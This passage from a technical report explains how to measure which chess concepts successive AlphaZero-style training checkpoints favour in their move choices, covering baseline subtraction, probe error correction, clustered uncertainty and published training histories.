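A uniformly random choice would attack the queen 4 times in 20, so the baseline is 0.20. The policy attacks the queen with probability 0.60, which makes the selection effect 0.40. If we count only the top move, which is the quiet pawn move, the presence rate in this position is 0 and the selection effect is −0.20. Both results are correct because the checkpoint puts most of its probability on attacking the queen but splits it among four moves, each less likely than the pawn move.

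The expected concept change is 0.60, since the concept starts at 0 and ends at 1 with that probability. A uniform choice would have produced an expected change of 0.20. The difference is again 0.40 because the value before the move, c(s), is the same however the move is chosen, so it cancels in the subtraction. For mobility or king safety, the same subtraction gives a counterpart to the selection effect. Without the subtraction, a positive expected change could mean only that most legal moves in those positions increase mobility.

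The baseline should be an average of the rates for individual positions, because a player chooses one move in each position and the presence rate counts every position once. Suppose one position has 40 legal moves, 2 of which attack the queen, and another has 5, of which 3 do. The baseline is the average of 0.05 and 0.60, which is 0.325. Pooling all the legal moves is an easy mistake, and would give 5 out of 45, or about 0.11, because positions with many legal moves would count for more.

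In some positions no legal move attacks the queen, and in others every legal move does. In both cases the checkpoint's choice of move cannot change whether the queen is attacked, so including these positions dilutes the selection effect. If an attack is impossible in half the positions, a checkpoint that attacks the queen at every opportunity has a presence rate of only 0.50. Reporting how many positions offer a real choice lets readers compare sets with different proportions of them.

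After White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 legal replies. McGrath and colleagues tracked the combined probability of four of the best-known ones. In the untrained network it was about 20%, the baseline that a uniform choice would give. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps it rose to about 80%. In this report's terms, the selection effect for "one of the four standard replies" went from about 0 to 0.60.

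The starting value can be used to check the calculation. An untrained policy of this kind is roughly uniform, so its selection effect, computed from the whole policy, should be near zero for any concept. If the first checkpoint seems to favour attacks on the queen, a coding mistake is a more likely explanation than a strategy.

Two checkpoints can have the same presence rate but very different selection effects. Suppose, for illustration, that each attacks the queen after 30% of its moves, but the baseline is 28% for the first and 15% for the second. The selection effects are then 2 and 15 percentage points. The first checkpoint attacks the queen only slightly more often than a random mover would in the same positions, while the second does so twice as often as a random mover would.

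This situation can't arise with a fixed set of positions. The baseline depends only on the starting positions and the rules, so two checkpoints tested on the same positions have the same baseline. The difference between their selection effects therefore equals the difference between their presence rates. Correcting for the baseline matters when checkpoints move in different positions, as they do in their own games. It also matters when comparing concepts, because some are much easier to produce by accident.

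A uniform choice is only a reference point. It does not resemble real play, because it gives a move that loses immediately the same weight as the best move. A positive selection effect therefore means that the concept occurs with the checkpoint's moves more often than with uniformly random ones. Good moves may attack queens more often than bad moves do, in which case any competent player would show a positive effect.

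The baseline also limits the size of the effect. With a baseline of 0.28, the effect can't exceed 0.72, and with a baseline of 0.80, it can't exceed 0.20. A study should therefore report the presence rate and the baseline alongside the effect.

### The change of perspective after a move

Many chess concepts are defined in terms of "the player", meaning whoever is to move, and "the opponent". The meaning of such a concept can silently reverse after White moves, because it is then Black's turn. For example, one concept that McGrath and colleagues probed is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. Before White's move, the function computes whether White can take Black's queen, but after the move, the same function computes whether Black can take White's.

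In the running example, the White knight moves to c3 and attacks the Black queen on d5. That function returns 0 for the resulting position unless White has left its own queen where Black can take it, so it counts White's blunders instead of White's threats. As a network improves, it will probably leave its queen hanging less often, and the count would fall. The researcher might then report that the network had learned to attack queens less.

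AlphaZero's input also switches perspective after each move. McGrath and colleagues explain that it always shows the board from the side of the player to move, with that player's pieces listed first, and turns the board around when Black is to move. This affects anything that reads the network's input or activations, including probes. For example, a probe trained to detect that the opponent's queen can be captured will apply to the other player's queen after the move.

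Numerical concepts and value estimates instead change sign when the turn passes. If White's move leads to a position with a value estimate of −0.4, that is good for White, because the estimate is now from Black's perspective. Scores that subtract Black's total from White's don't change when the turn passes, but a rise is good for White and bad for Black, so the researcher has to reverse the sign whenever Black made the move. Sandmann and colleagues avoid both problems by judging the positions before and after the move from the perspective of the player who makes it.

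The safest solution is to write the concept as a function of a position and a colour, and to pass it the colour of the player who has just moved. The function should then look up which squares that player's pieces attack. Giving the turn back to White and listing the legal captures can fail when a knight attacks the king and the queen at once. Black is then in check, and a position with Black in check and White to move is illegal, so the software may reject it. Such forks are among the strongest attacks on a queen, so an error there would exclude some of the most important cases.

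Two simple tests catch most mistakes of this kind. The first uses a handful of positions where only one of the two queens is under attack, so swapping them changes the answer. The second turns the board around and exchanges the colours of all the pieces and of the player who moved, which should leave the concept's value the same.

### Positions where two checkpoints disagree

Checkpoints from late in training play the same move in many positions. Those positions don't show how the checkpoints' choices differ, so a researcher may prefer to keep only positions where the checkpoints choose different moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* when they looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They compared AlphaZero with an earlier checkpoint, saved at 512,000 training steps, which was 75 Elo points weaker. They collected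 3,974 positions, from 1,308 games, in which the two chose different moves.

A difference of 75 Elo points is small. Under the standard Elo formula, the stronger version should average about 0.61 points per game, where 0.5 means the two are equal. (A footnote in the paper gives 0.68, which corresponds to a gap of about 130 points.) The two versions should therefore share most of their basic chess knowledge, and the positions where they choose different moves are more likely to involve something subtle that the later version has learned. In some of these positions, the two moves will still be nearly equally good, so we can infer little about either version from its choice.

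To extract concepts from such positions, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search, which explores the continuation AlphaZero chooses in each position and others that turn out worse. They recorded the network's activations along both kinds of continuation. They then looked for a concept vector using convex optimisation, a family of methods that can reliably find the best solution to certain problems. A concept vector is a list of weights that gives the chosen continuation a higher score than the rejected ones. Among such vectors, the method selects for a small sum of absolute weights, much as the L1 penalty does for a probe. The change of perspective appears here too, because the activations along a continuation alternate between the player's side and the opponent's.

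At this stage a concept vector has no name and may not mean anything, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could be taught. They found positions that scored highly on the vector and took an earlier checkpoint that seldom chose AlphaZero's moves there. They trained this "student" to imitate AlphaZero's policy on some of the positions, then measured how often it agreed with AlphaZero's top move on unseen ones. For comparison, they repeated the training with positions drawn from AlphaZero's games without regard to the concept. They kept a concept only if training on its own positions raised agreement more, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

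The novelty test compared the concept vectors with two collections of activations, one from human games and one from AlphaZero's games. The researchers reduced each collection to a set of basic directions and tried to rebuild each concept vector by combining them. If the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than those from human games, the concept counted as new. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, describes how they then taught the new concepts to four grandmasters.

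The teachability test comes closer to measuring choice than probe accuracy does, because the student has to play different moves to pass. But the student, like a probe, could be learning something that only accompanies the concept. The novelty test does not show what a network favours. It would discard king safety even if king safety dominated AlphaZero's choices, because human players already know about it. Schut and colleagues did not set out to measure how often either checkpoint chose a concept, so their results contain no presence rates.

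A sample of disagreements also exaggerates how much two checkpoints differ overall. Wherever they choose the same move they produce the same selected position, so the difference between their presence rates there is zero. Over the full set of positions,

difference in presence rates = d × (difference among the disagreements)

where d is the share of positions in which they disagree. Suppose two checkpoints choose different moves in 1,000 positions out of 10,000, and in those positions the later one attacks the queen 50% of the time and the earlier one 20%. The gap of 30 percentage points in the sample is a gap of only 3 points over the full set. A researcher who saves the disagreements and forgets to record how many positions it took to find them can't make this conversion.

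A sample of positions where two checkpoints disagree almost entirely misses the habits they share. If both attack the queen whenever they can, and both do it the same way, the sample excludes those positions. The sample is also specific to one pair of checkpoints. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, each with its own set of disagreements, and combining rates from different sets into a single curve would bring back the problem that fixed starting positions were meant to solve. Disagreements are useful for finding a concept worth counting, but the researcher should do the counting on the full set.

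## Correcting for detector error and stating the uncertainty

A rule can identify attacked queens in every position without error. There is no agreed rule for an exposed king, so researchers have to count those positions using a probe trained on human labels. The probe's errors don't cancel out. They can shift the presence rate by more than the change a researcher hopes to detect, and by a different amount at each checkpoint.

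A probe's sensitivity is the share of positions with the concept that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of positions without the concept that it labels correctly. A probe for exposed kings with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 misses 10% of the positions where the king is exposed and wrongly flags 5% of the positions where it is safe.

### Overcounting rare concepts

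Suppose a checkpoint exposes the enemy king in 2% of its selected positions. Out of 1,000 positions, 20 contain an exposed king, and this probe flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 positions. The measured rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and almost three quarters of the flagged positions are false alarms.

The usual probe score doesn't reveal this because it comes from test sets that are half positive and half negative, like those of McGrath and colleagues. On such a set, this probe is 92.5% accurate and scores 0.85. Fitting on balanced data also gives false alarms in 5% of negatives the same weight as misses in 5% of positives. But the checkpoint's selected positions contain 49 negatives for every positive, so false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Raising the probe's threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

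Medical testing has the same problem. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an antibody test that catches every true case and has a specificity of 99%. If 1% of people have the antibodies, nearly 2% test positive.

For common concepts the bias goes the other way. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, an imperfect detector overcounts when the true rate is below

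(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and undercounts when it is above. For the probe in the example, the dividing line is one third.

### A trend without a change in play

A probe's error rates can change during training, especially if each checkpoint has its own probe. This can make comparisons between checkpoints misleading, whereas a constant bias would still allow them. In the invented example below, an early and a late checkpoint expose the king equally often, and only the probe improves.

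| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True presence rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Exposed kings found, as a share of all positions | 8% | 9.5% |
| False alarms, as a share of all positions | 9% | 2.7% |
| Reported presence rate | 17% | 12.2% |

The reported rate falls by almost 5 percentage points because the late probe raises fewer false alarms, and this drop outweighs the additional exposed kings it detects. A researcher looking only at the reported rate might conclude that the network now placed less emphasis on attacking the king.

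Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true baseline rate is 4%, so the true selection effect is 6 points at both checkpoints. If the probes make errors at the same rates on the positions that random moves produce, the measured baselines are 12.8% and 6.7%, and the measured selection effect rises from 4.2 to 5.5 points. The measured presence rate falls while the measured selection effect rises, although neither true value has changed.

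### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The probe's positives consist of the true cases it catches and its false alarms, so

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

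and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. For the early checkpoint it gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.10, and for the late one (0.122 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.92 = 0.10. The corrected rates are equal, so the apparent fall from 0.17 to 0.122 came from detector error.

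The denominator, called Youden's J, equals the probe's score on a balanced test set. Dividing by J also enlarges the random error. With 10,000 independent positions, a perfect detector would measure a rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points. The early probe's reported rate has a standard error of 0.38 points, and dividing by 0.70 increases this to 0.54.

That calculation treats the sensitivity and specificity as known. In practice the researcher estimates both from a limited number of positions that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty. Rosin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues give the full variance, which is approximately

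[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here r is the reported rate, t the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The probe has labelled n selected positions, and people have labelled m₁ positions that contain the concept and m₀ that don't. With 500 labelled positions of each kind, the early checkpoint's standard error rises to 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 6.4% to 13.6%. Running the probe on more positions would hardly narrow this interval, because about nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity.

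Correcting for test error can widen an interval considerably. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives an example from a survey of disease in Santa Clara. The uncorrected rate was 1.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.11% to 1.97%. One standard method of allowing for test error widened the interval to between 0.20% and 3.50%.

People's time is usually the scarce resource, so it matters which positions they label. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best ratio of negatives to positives:

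m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

For the early checkpoint, this gives about 3.5 negatives for every positive. Splitting the same 1,000 labels in that ratio reduces the standard error from 1.8 to about 1.5 points.

The correction can also give an impossible negative rate if the reported rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. Rosin and colleagues got a negative estimate in a North Carolina study and followed the usual practice of setting it to zero. A detector that never fires is a worse problem, because no correction can recover a rate from it. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of automated checks on AI agents, reports that a check flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

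Other estimators can be more precise than the plain correction. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) found that the plain correction gave the longest confidence intervals of the methods it compared. One method with shorter intervals averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its yes/no answers, then applies a similar correction. The plain correction is still a sensible starting point because it is easier to check by hand.

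### Measuring errors on each checkpoint's own positions

As Lee and colleagues explain, the correction works only if the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled set as on the positions being counted. The proportion of exposed kings can differ between the two sets, because sensitivity is measured only on positions with an exposed king and specificity only on positions without one.

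That condition can fail even if the probe never changes. Suppose a probe on a fixed reference network detects 95% of kings that have lost their pawn cover, but only 60% of kings exposed along an open diagonal. Lost pawn cover accounts for 90% of the exposed kings after the early checkpoint's moves and 50% after the late one's. The probe's sensitivity then falls from 0.915 to 0.775, purely because the late checkpoint exposes kings in a different way. (These figures are invented.)

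Real probe errors can cluster in this way. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. A checkpoint that threatened queens more often would therefore probably produce more of this probe's worst errors.

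Applying error rates measured at one checkpoint to another can be worse than making no correction. In the example with a true rate of 10% throughout, suppose the researcher measures the errors at the early checkpoint and uses them to correct both rates. The corrected early rate is 10%, as it should be, but the corrected late rate is (0.122 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70, or 3.1%. The correction increases the false decline from 4.8 points to 6.9 points.

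*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a correction with shared error rates gave the wrong answer, with a 95% interval that excluded the right one. A language model graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

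Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the rate in a labelled sample of each model's own answers and adjusts it using the difference between the grader's results on the full set and on that sample. If the grader is poor, the adjustment is small and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

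For a chess study, this means drawing a random sample from each checkpoint's selected positions and having people label the positions without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If the concept is rare, a random sample will contain few positives. Adding positions that the probe flagged supplies more positives but underrepresents the exposed kings that the probe missed, which overstates its sensitivity unless the researcher weights the sample to compensate.

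### Concept detection on unfamiliar chess positions

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes work on unfamiliar positions. They studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much worse at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game.

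The researchers chose six strategic concepts from a collection of 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess. Strong players then labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The researchers trained three types of probe on standard positions and tested them on both standard and Chess960 positions. The results below are for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of activations, much like the probes described earlier.

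| Concept | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Queenside pawn advances | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Centre control | 70.6% | 69.2% |

Accuracy fell for every concept with every type of probe. The 18 drops range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, whereas the abstract describes a drop of 10–20%.

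Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but their results also suggest that the Chess960 positions may be harder. For several concepts, probes trained on Chess960 were even less accurate on Chess960 positions than probes trained on standard chess, though the small training set could also explain this. For counting concepts, the cause matters less than the fact that the same probe can have different error rates on different kinds of positions.

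The study reports accuracy without separating sensitivity from specificity, so its numbers can't be used directly in the correction. As a rough illustration, suppose the sensitivity and specificity for knight outposts both equal the accuracy, and that outposts occur in 10% of both standard and Chess960 positions. The probe would flag outposts in 26% of standard positions and 36% of Chess960 positions, a rise of 10 points with no change in the true rate. Correcting the Chess960 figure with error rates from standard chess would still give an estimated rate of 26%, instead of the true 10%.

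These results come from one finished network, not a series of checkpoints. With 40 positive positions per concept, a sensitivity of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the individual drops are imprecise. Two checkpoints that move from the same starting positions will also produce boards far more alike than those from standard chess and Chess960. The risk is greater when each checkpoint plays its own games.

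### Positions from the same game

The standard errors so far are correct only if each position is independent evidence, but positions from the same game are often correlated. For example, a king exposed on move 20 is often still exposed on move 22. This is why McGrath and colleagues capped AlphaZero's training data at an average of 30 positions per game.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between games. With m positions per game, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

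design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a study uses 30 positions from each of 1,000 games, and the within-game correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 30,000 positions carry as much information as about 3,100 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which is about 3.1 here. For a rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.54 percentage points.

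*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Adding games reduces the uncertainty much more than adding positions per game. With a within-game correlation of 0.3, a single game gives no more information than about 3.3 independent positions, however many the researcher takes from it. One position from each of 3,100 games would be about as informative as 30 from each of 1,000.

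### Resampling whole games

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To respect the dependence within games, the researcher draws whole games instead of positions. For a comparison of two checkpoints on a fixed set of starting positions, the procedure is:

1. Draw games at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some games will appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the positions from each game drawn.
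2. Redraw the human-labelled positions by game as well, and recompute each checkpoint's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Calculate both corrected presence rates and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling individual positions would make the interval too narrow. In *Who Gets Named*, a bootstrap over single answers understated the width of the intervals by roughly a third.

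Both checkpoints should use the same games in each draw. Some games contain many chances to expose a king, which raises both checkpoints' rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of this shared variation. Applying the design effect to each rate separately and then combining the two would ignore this and could overstate the uncertainty. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparing models on the same prompts.

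### Variation between training runs

A narrow interval from this bootstrap can show that two particular checkpoints differ, but not that another network trained in the same way would change in the same direction. Each training run starts from different random parameters and generates different games, so a claim about the training method requires several runs, and the sample size is the number of runs.

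Suppose three runs show changes of +6, +2 and −1 percentage points. The average is 2.3 points, but the standard 95% confidence interval for three measurements extends from about −6 to +11. Adding a million positions to each run would barely narrow it. Saving more checkpoints from the same runs wouldn't help either, because neighbouring checkpoints share almost all their training.

### Testing many concepts and checkpoints

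McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 concepts of their own in addition to those from Stockfish. Testing 116 concepts for a change between two checkpoints at a 5% significance threshold would produce about six false findings on average if none had really changed. Testing each concept on all 190 pairs among 20 checkpoints would produce about 1,100. A researcher who looks over the curves and tests only the steepest rise runs the same risk, because they chose it by informally comparing it with all the others.

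The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 116 tests, a result would need a p-value below about 0.0004. This limits the chance of at least one false finding to 5%, but it will miss many real changes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among those reported below a chosen level, such as 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as findings.

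A researcher can also split the games in two, use one half to look for promising concepts and checkpoints, and test only those on the other half. This keeps the number of tests small without making the researcher guess which concepts will change. Both halves still come from the same network, so the researcher should then check whether any change confirmed by the test also appears in a separate training run.

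## What published training histories show

No published study seems to report how often a set of concepts appears in the positions that successive checkpoints select. Several have tracked related measures, such as how easily a probe can read a concept, how closely the value estimate tracks it, or how often a network makes a particular move. McGrath and colleagues did all three for AlphaZero in chess, and Lovering and colleagues combined probes with tests of play in Hex. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues counted the behaviours of agents learning Capture the Flag, a team video game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), Nagar and Tan examined the internals of small language models as they learned tic-tac-toe.

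| Study | Quantity followed during training | How it differs from a presence rate |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Probe accuracy on human games | It involves no chosen moves |
| McGrath and colleagues | Weight of each concept in predicting the value estimate | It describes how the network judges positions |
| McGrath and colleagues | Policy's probability for particular moves | It covers a few opening positions |
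| Lovering and colleagues | Share of test boards on which the agent finds the right reply | On most of the boards, any other reply loses |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Occurrences of a behaviour per game | It has no baseline |
| Nagar and Tan | How cleanly a property separates boards in the network's activations | It involves no chosen moves |

### When concepts become readable

In AlphaZero, many chess concepts start to become readable at about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. One is Stockfish's total score, which combines material, king safety, mobility and the engine's other measures of a position. Before 16,000 steps, the probes of McGrath and colleagues recovered very little of this score. By 64,000 steps, a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of its variation, and the curve levelled off at about 128,000. A network can keep learning and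 playing better long after a probe curve flattens. The AlphaZero checkpoint that Schut and colleagues took from step 512,000 was still 75 Elo points weaker than the later version.

The timing is probably not specific to one training run. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second run, which started from different random parameters, and its curves closely resembled those of the first.

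Concepts also develop from layer to layer within a single pass through the network. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so tracing a bishop's attack across the board takes several layers. A probe on an early layer can detect an attack on the queen only if the attacker is nearby. This is why probes for check and for capturing the queen improve over the first several layers. Probes for whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn keep improving through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search.

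In well-trained networks, probes read Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops) best at an early layer, and their accuracy drops sharply in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities as intermediate steps. It may then discard them, or keep them in a form that a weighted sum can't read. For example, once the network has turned a threat to a rook into a higher probability of capturing it, a general score for threats may no longer be useful in the last layers.

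The Hex results fit this explanation. Lovering and colleagues placed each pattern on boards where using it wins at once and on boards where it helps only later. Probes detected the patterns best in the final layers when they were immediately useful, and in the middle layers when they helped only later. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Immediately useful patterns may feed directly into the choice of move, or recognising an immediate win may take information from the whole board, and so more layers.

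When only the last layer is probed, a fall in the score for threats during training could mean that the network gives threats less weight, but it could equally mean that the network has become better at turning threats into moves. Other concepts scored poorly at every layer, including how many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as that player's bishop. Many of these concepts involve pawns, and the sparsity penalty may partly explain their low scores, because a position usually contains more pawns than other pieces.

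The Capture the Flag agents also learned to represent some things much earlier than others. Jaderberg and colleagues labelled each moment of play with 200 yes/no features, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, and trained probes to read them. The agents first learned about their own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging opponents and their teammate's situation.

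The way the agent represented whether its teammate held the flag also changed during training. After 45,000 games, this information could be decoded with a probe from many activations together. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active if and only if the teammate held the flag. Someone who started from the finished agent and traced only that neuron back through training would have dated the knowledge about 155,000 games too late.

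### When the value estimate starts to follow a concept

The weights that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's value estimate come closest to showing which concepts most affected the network's evaluations. They divided each of the six Stockfish concepts by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable, and fitted the weights at each checkpoint on 100,000 positions.

Material starts to predict the value estimate at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow at 32,000 steps and beyond. Space, which counts safe squares in the centre, gets a fairly low weight late in training, and imbalance contributes almost nothing. These step counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, McGrath and colleagues write that the network learns material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and that mobility starts to matter in the same period.

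A separate fit predicted the network's value estimate from piece counts alone. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights had come close to the values beginners usually learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

A rising weight for king safety shows that the value estimate has begun to vary with king safety. This does not necessarily mean that the network's emphasis has shifted from material towards the king, because an untrained network has no basis for rating one position above another, and so every weight has to start near zero. The weight would also rise if the network had only just learned to recognise an exposed king. The timing fits this explanation, since many of these concepts become readable at about the same point. The ratio of two weights is better evidence of a shift in emphasis. If the weight for king safety doubled while the weight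 for material stayed the same, the estimate would depend relatively more on king safety than before.

### When standard openings appear

McGrath and colleagues also tracked the policy's moves directly and found that, for the first 25,000 steps, it spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. It then shifted to 1.e4, the two-square advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. The four standard replies to 1.e4 also became more likely, one of several rapid changes between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

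Entropy summarises the change by measuring how spread out the move probabilities are. An entropy of H bits corresponds to an even choice among 2ᴴ moves. For the first move, the untrained policy has an entropy of 4.32 bits, which corresponds to all 20 legal moves being equally likely. After a million steps, three training runs ended at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, or about seven or eight equally likely moves. Some of the remaining spread comes from the randomness that AlphaZero adds to its training games.

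Human players' first moves became more varied over time, the opposite of AlphaZero's trend during training. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone opened with 1.e4, so the entropy is only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

McGrath and colleagues think that a good opening move brings a tangible advantage only once the network knows enough about the value of the pieces, which would explain why it learns openings after piece values. The exact step at which opening play starts to develop rapidly also depends on the training setup. Every 1,000 steps, AlphaZero replaced the network that generated its games, so it had made 25 replacements by then. A faster or slower schedule would have changed the timing. The random games from the start of training can't explain the delay, because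 they had run out before step 250.

The timing of such changes is little help in predicting which moves a run will settle on. The best example is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move puts a bishop on b5. The table shows the policy's probabilities for three of Black's replies in four training runs, each after a million steps.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
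| 3...Nf6, a knight move that attacks White's king's pawn | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...a6, a pawn move that attacks White's bishop | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Bc5, a bishop move | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the knight move and two on the pawn move. According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major difference between these moves in chess theory. Suppose a researcher counts attacks on the opponent's bishops. In this position, the presence rate would be at least 89% in run 1 and at most about 6% in run 2. With only one run, the researcher might infer a strong preference for or against attacking bishops, depending on the run. Either result would come from a choice between two moves of nearly equal value, and small differences early in training could determine that choice.

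### Games between checkpoints

To study play beyond the opening, McGrath and colleagues gave Vladimir Kramnik a random sample of 100 games from each of three pairings of checkpoints. He assessed the games before seeing the team's other results.

He found the difference between 16,000 and 32,000 steps easiest to describe. The earlier checkpoint evaluated material only crudely, so it made bad exchanges in complicated positions and lost games because of them. The later one evaluated material well enough to exploit these mistakes. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw a difference in king safety and also thought the later checkpoint was somewhat stronger in every respect. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the main difference was again king safety. The later checkpoint was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted pieces that its opponent sacrificed for an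 attack, defended well, and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in slow positional play and in endgames.

His account agrees with the fitted weights, in which material also comes before king safety. He had not seen the weights, so the agreement is some evidence for that order. But the changes he describes are all improvements in judgement, which could happen without any change in what the network favours. The 128,000-step checkpoint would probably have extra material in more positions, but by his account this would be because it understood attacks better.

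Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win a piece, before positional play, whose benefits appear many moves later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy is almost uniform early in training, so the search spreads its 800 walks over many moves and can't look far ahead. As the policy learns to ignore bad moves, the same number of walks goes deeper, eventually far enough to reach the benefits of positional moves.

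To test this, Kramnik chose ten tactical and ten positional openings that are considered theoretically equal for both sides. Each pair of checkpoints played 100 games from every opening, at about one second per move. The table gives the results for the later checkpoint of each pair.

| Later against earlier checkpoint | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Estimated Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
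| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later checkpoint gained more in the tactical openings both times, but only by 22 and 29 points. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, which seems right. Even if all the games were independent, the differences would be about 1.2 and 2.5 standard errors. Games from the same opening are likely to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

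The pattern also doesn't quite match the claim. If positional skill arrived later, the gains in positional openings should eventually overtake the gains in tactical ones. They hadn't by 128,000 steps, the last point the matches cover.

### Play that improves before the probes do

The Hex study tests more directly whether an agent can use a concept. Lovering and colleagues tested seven patterns that help a player connect the sides of the board. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. The study also tested two kinds of cell that a player should leave alone. Dead cells can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells effectively belong to one player already.

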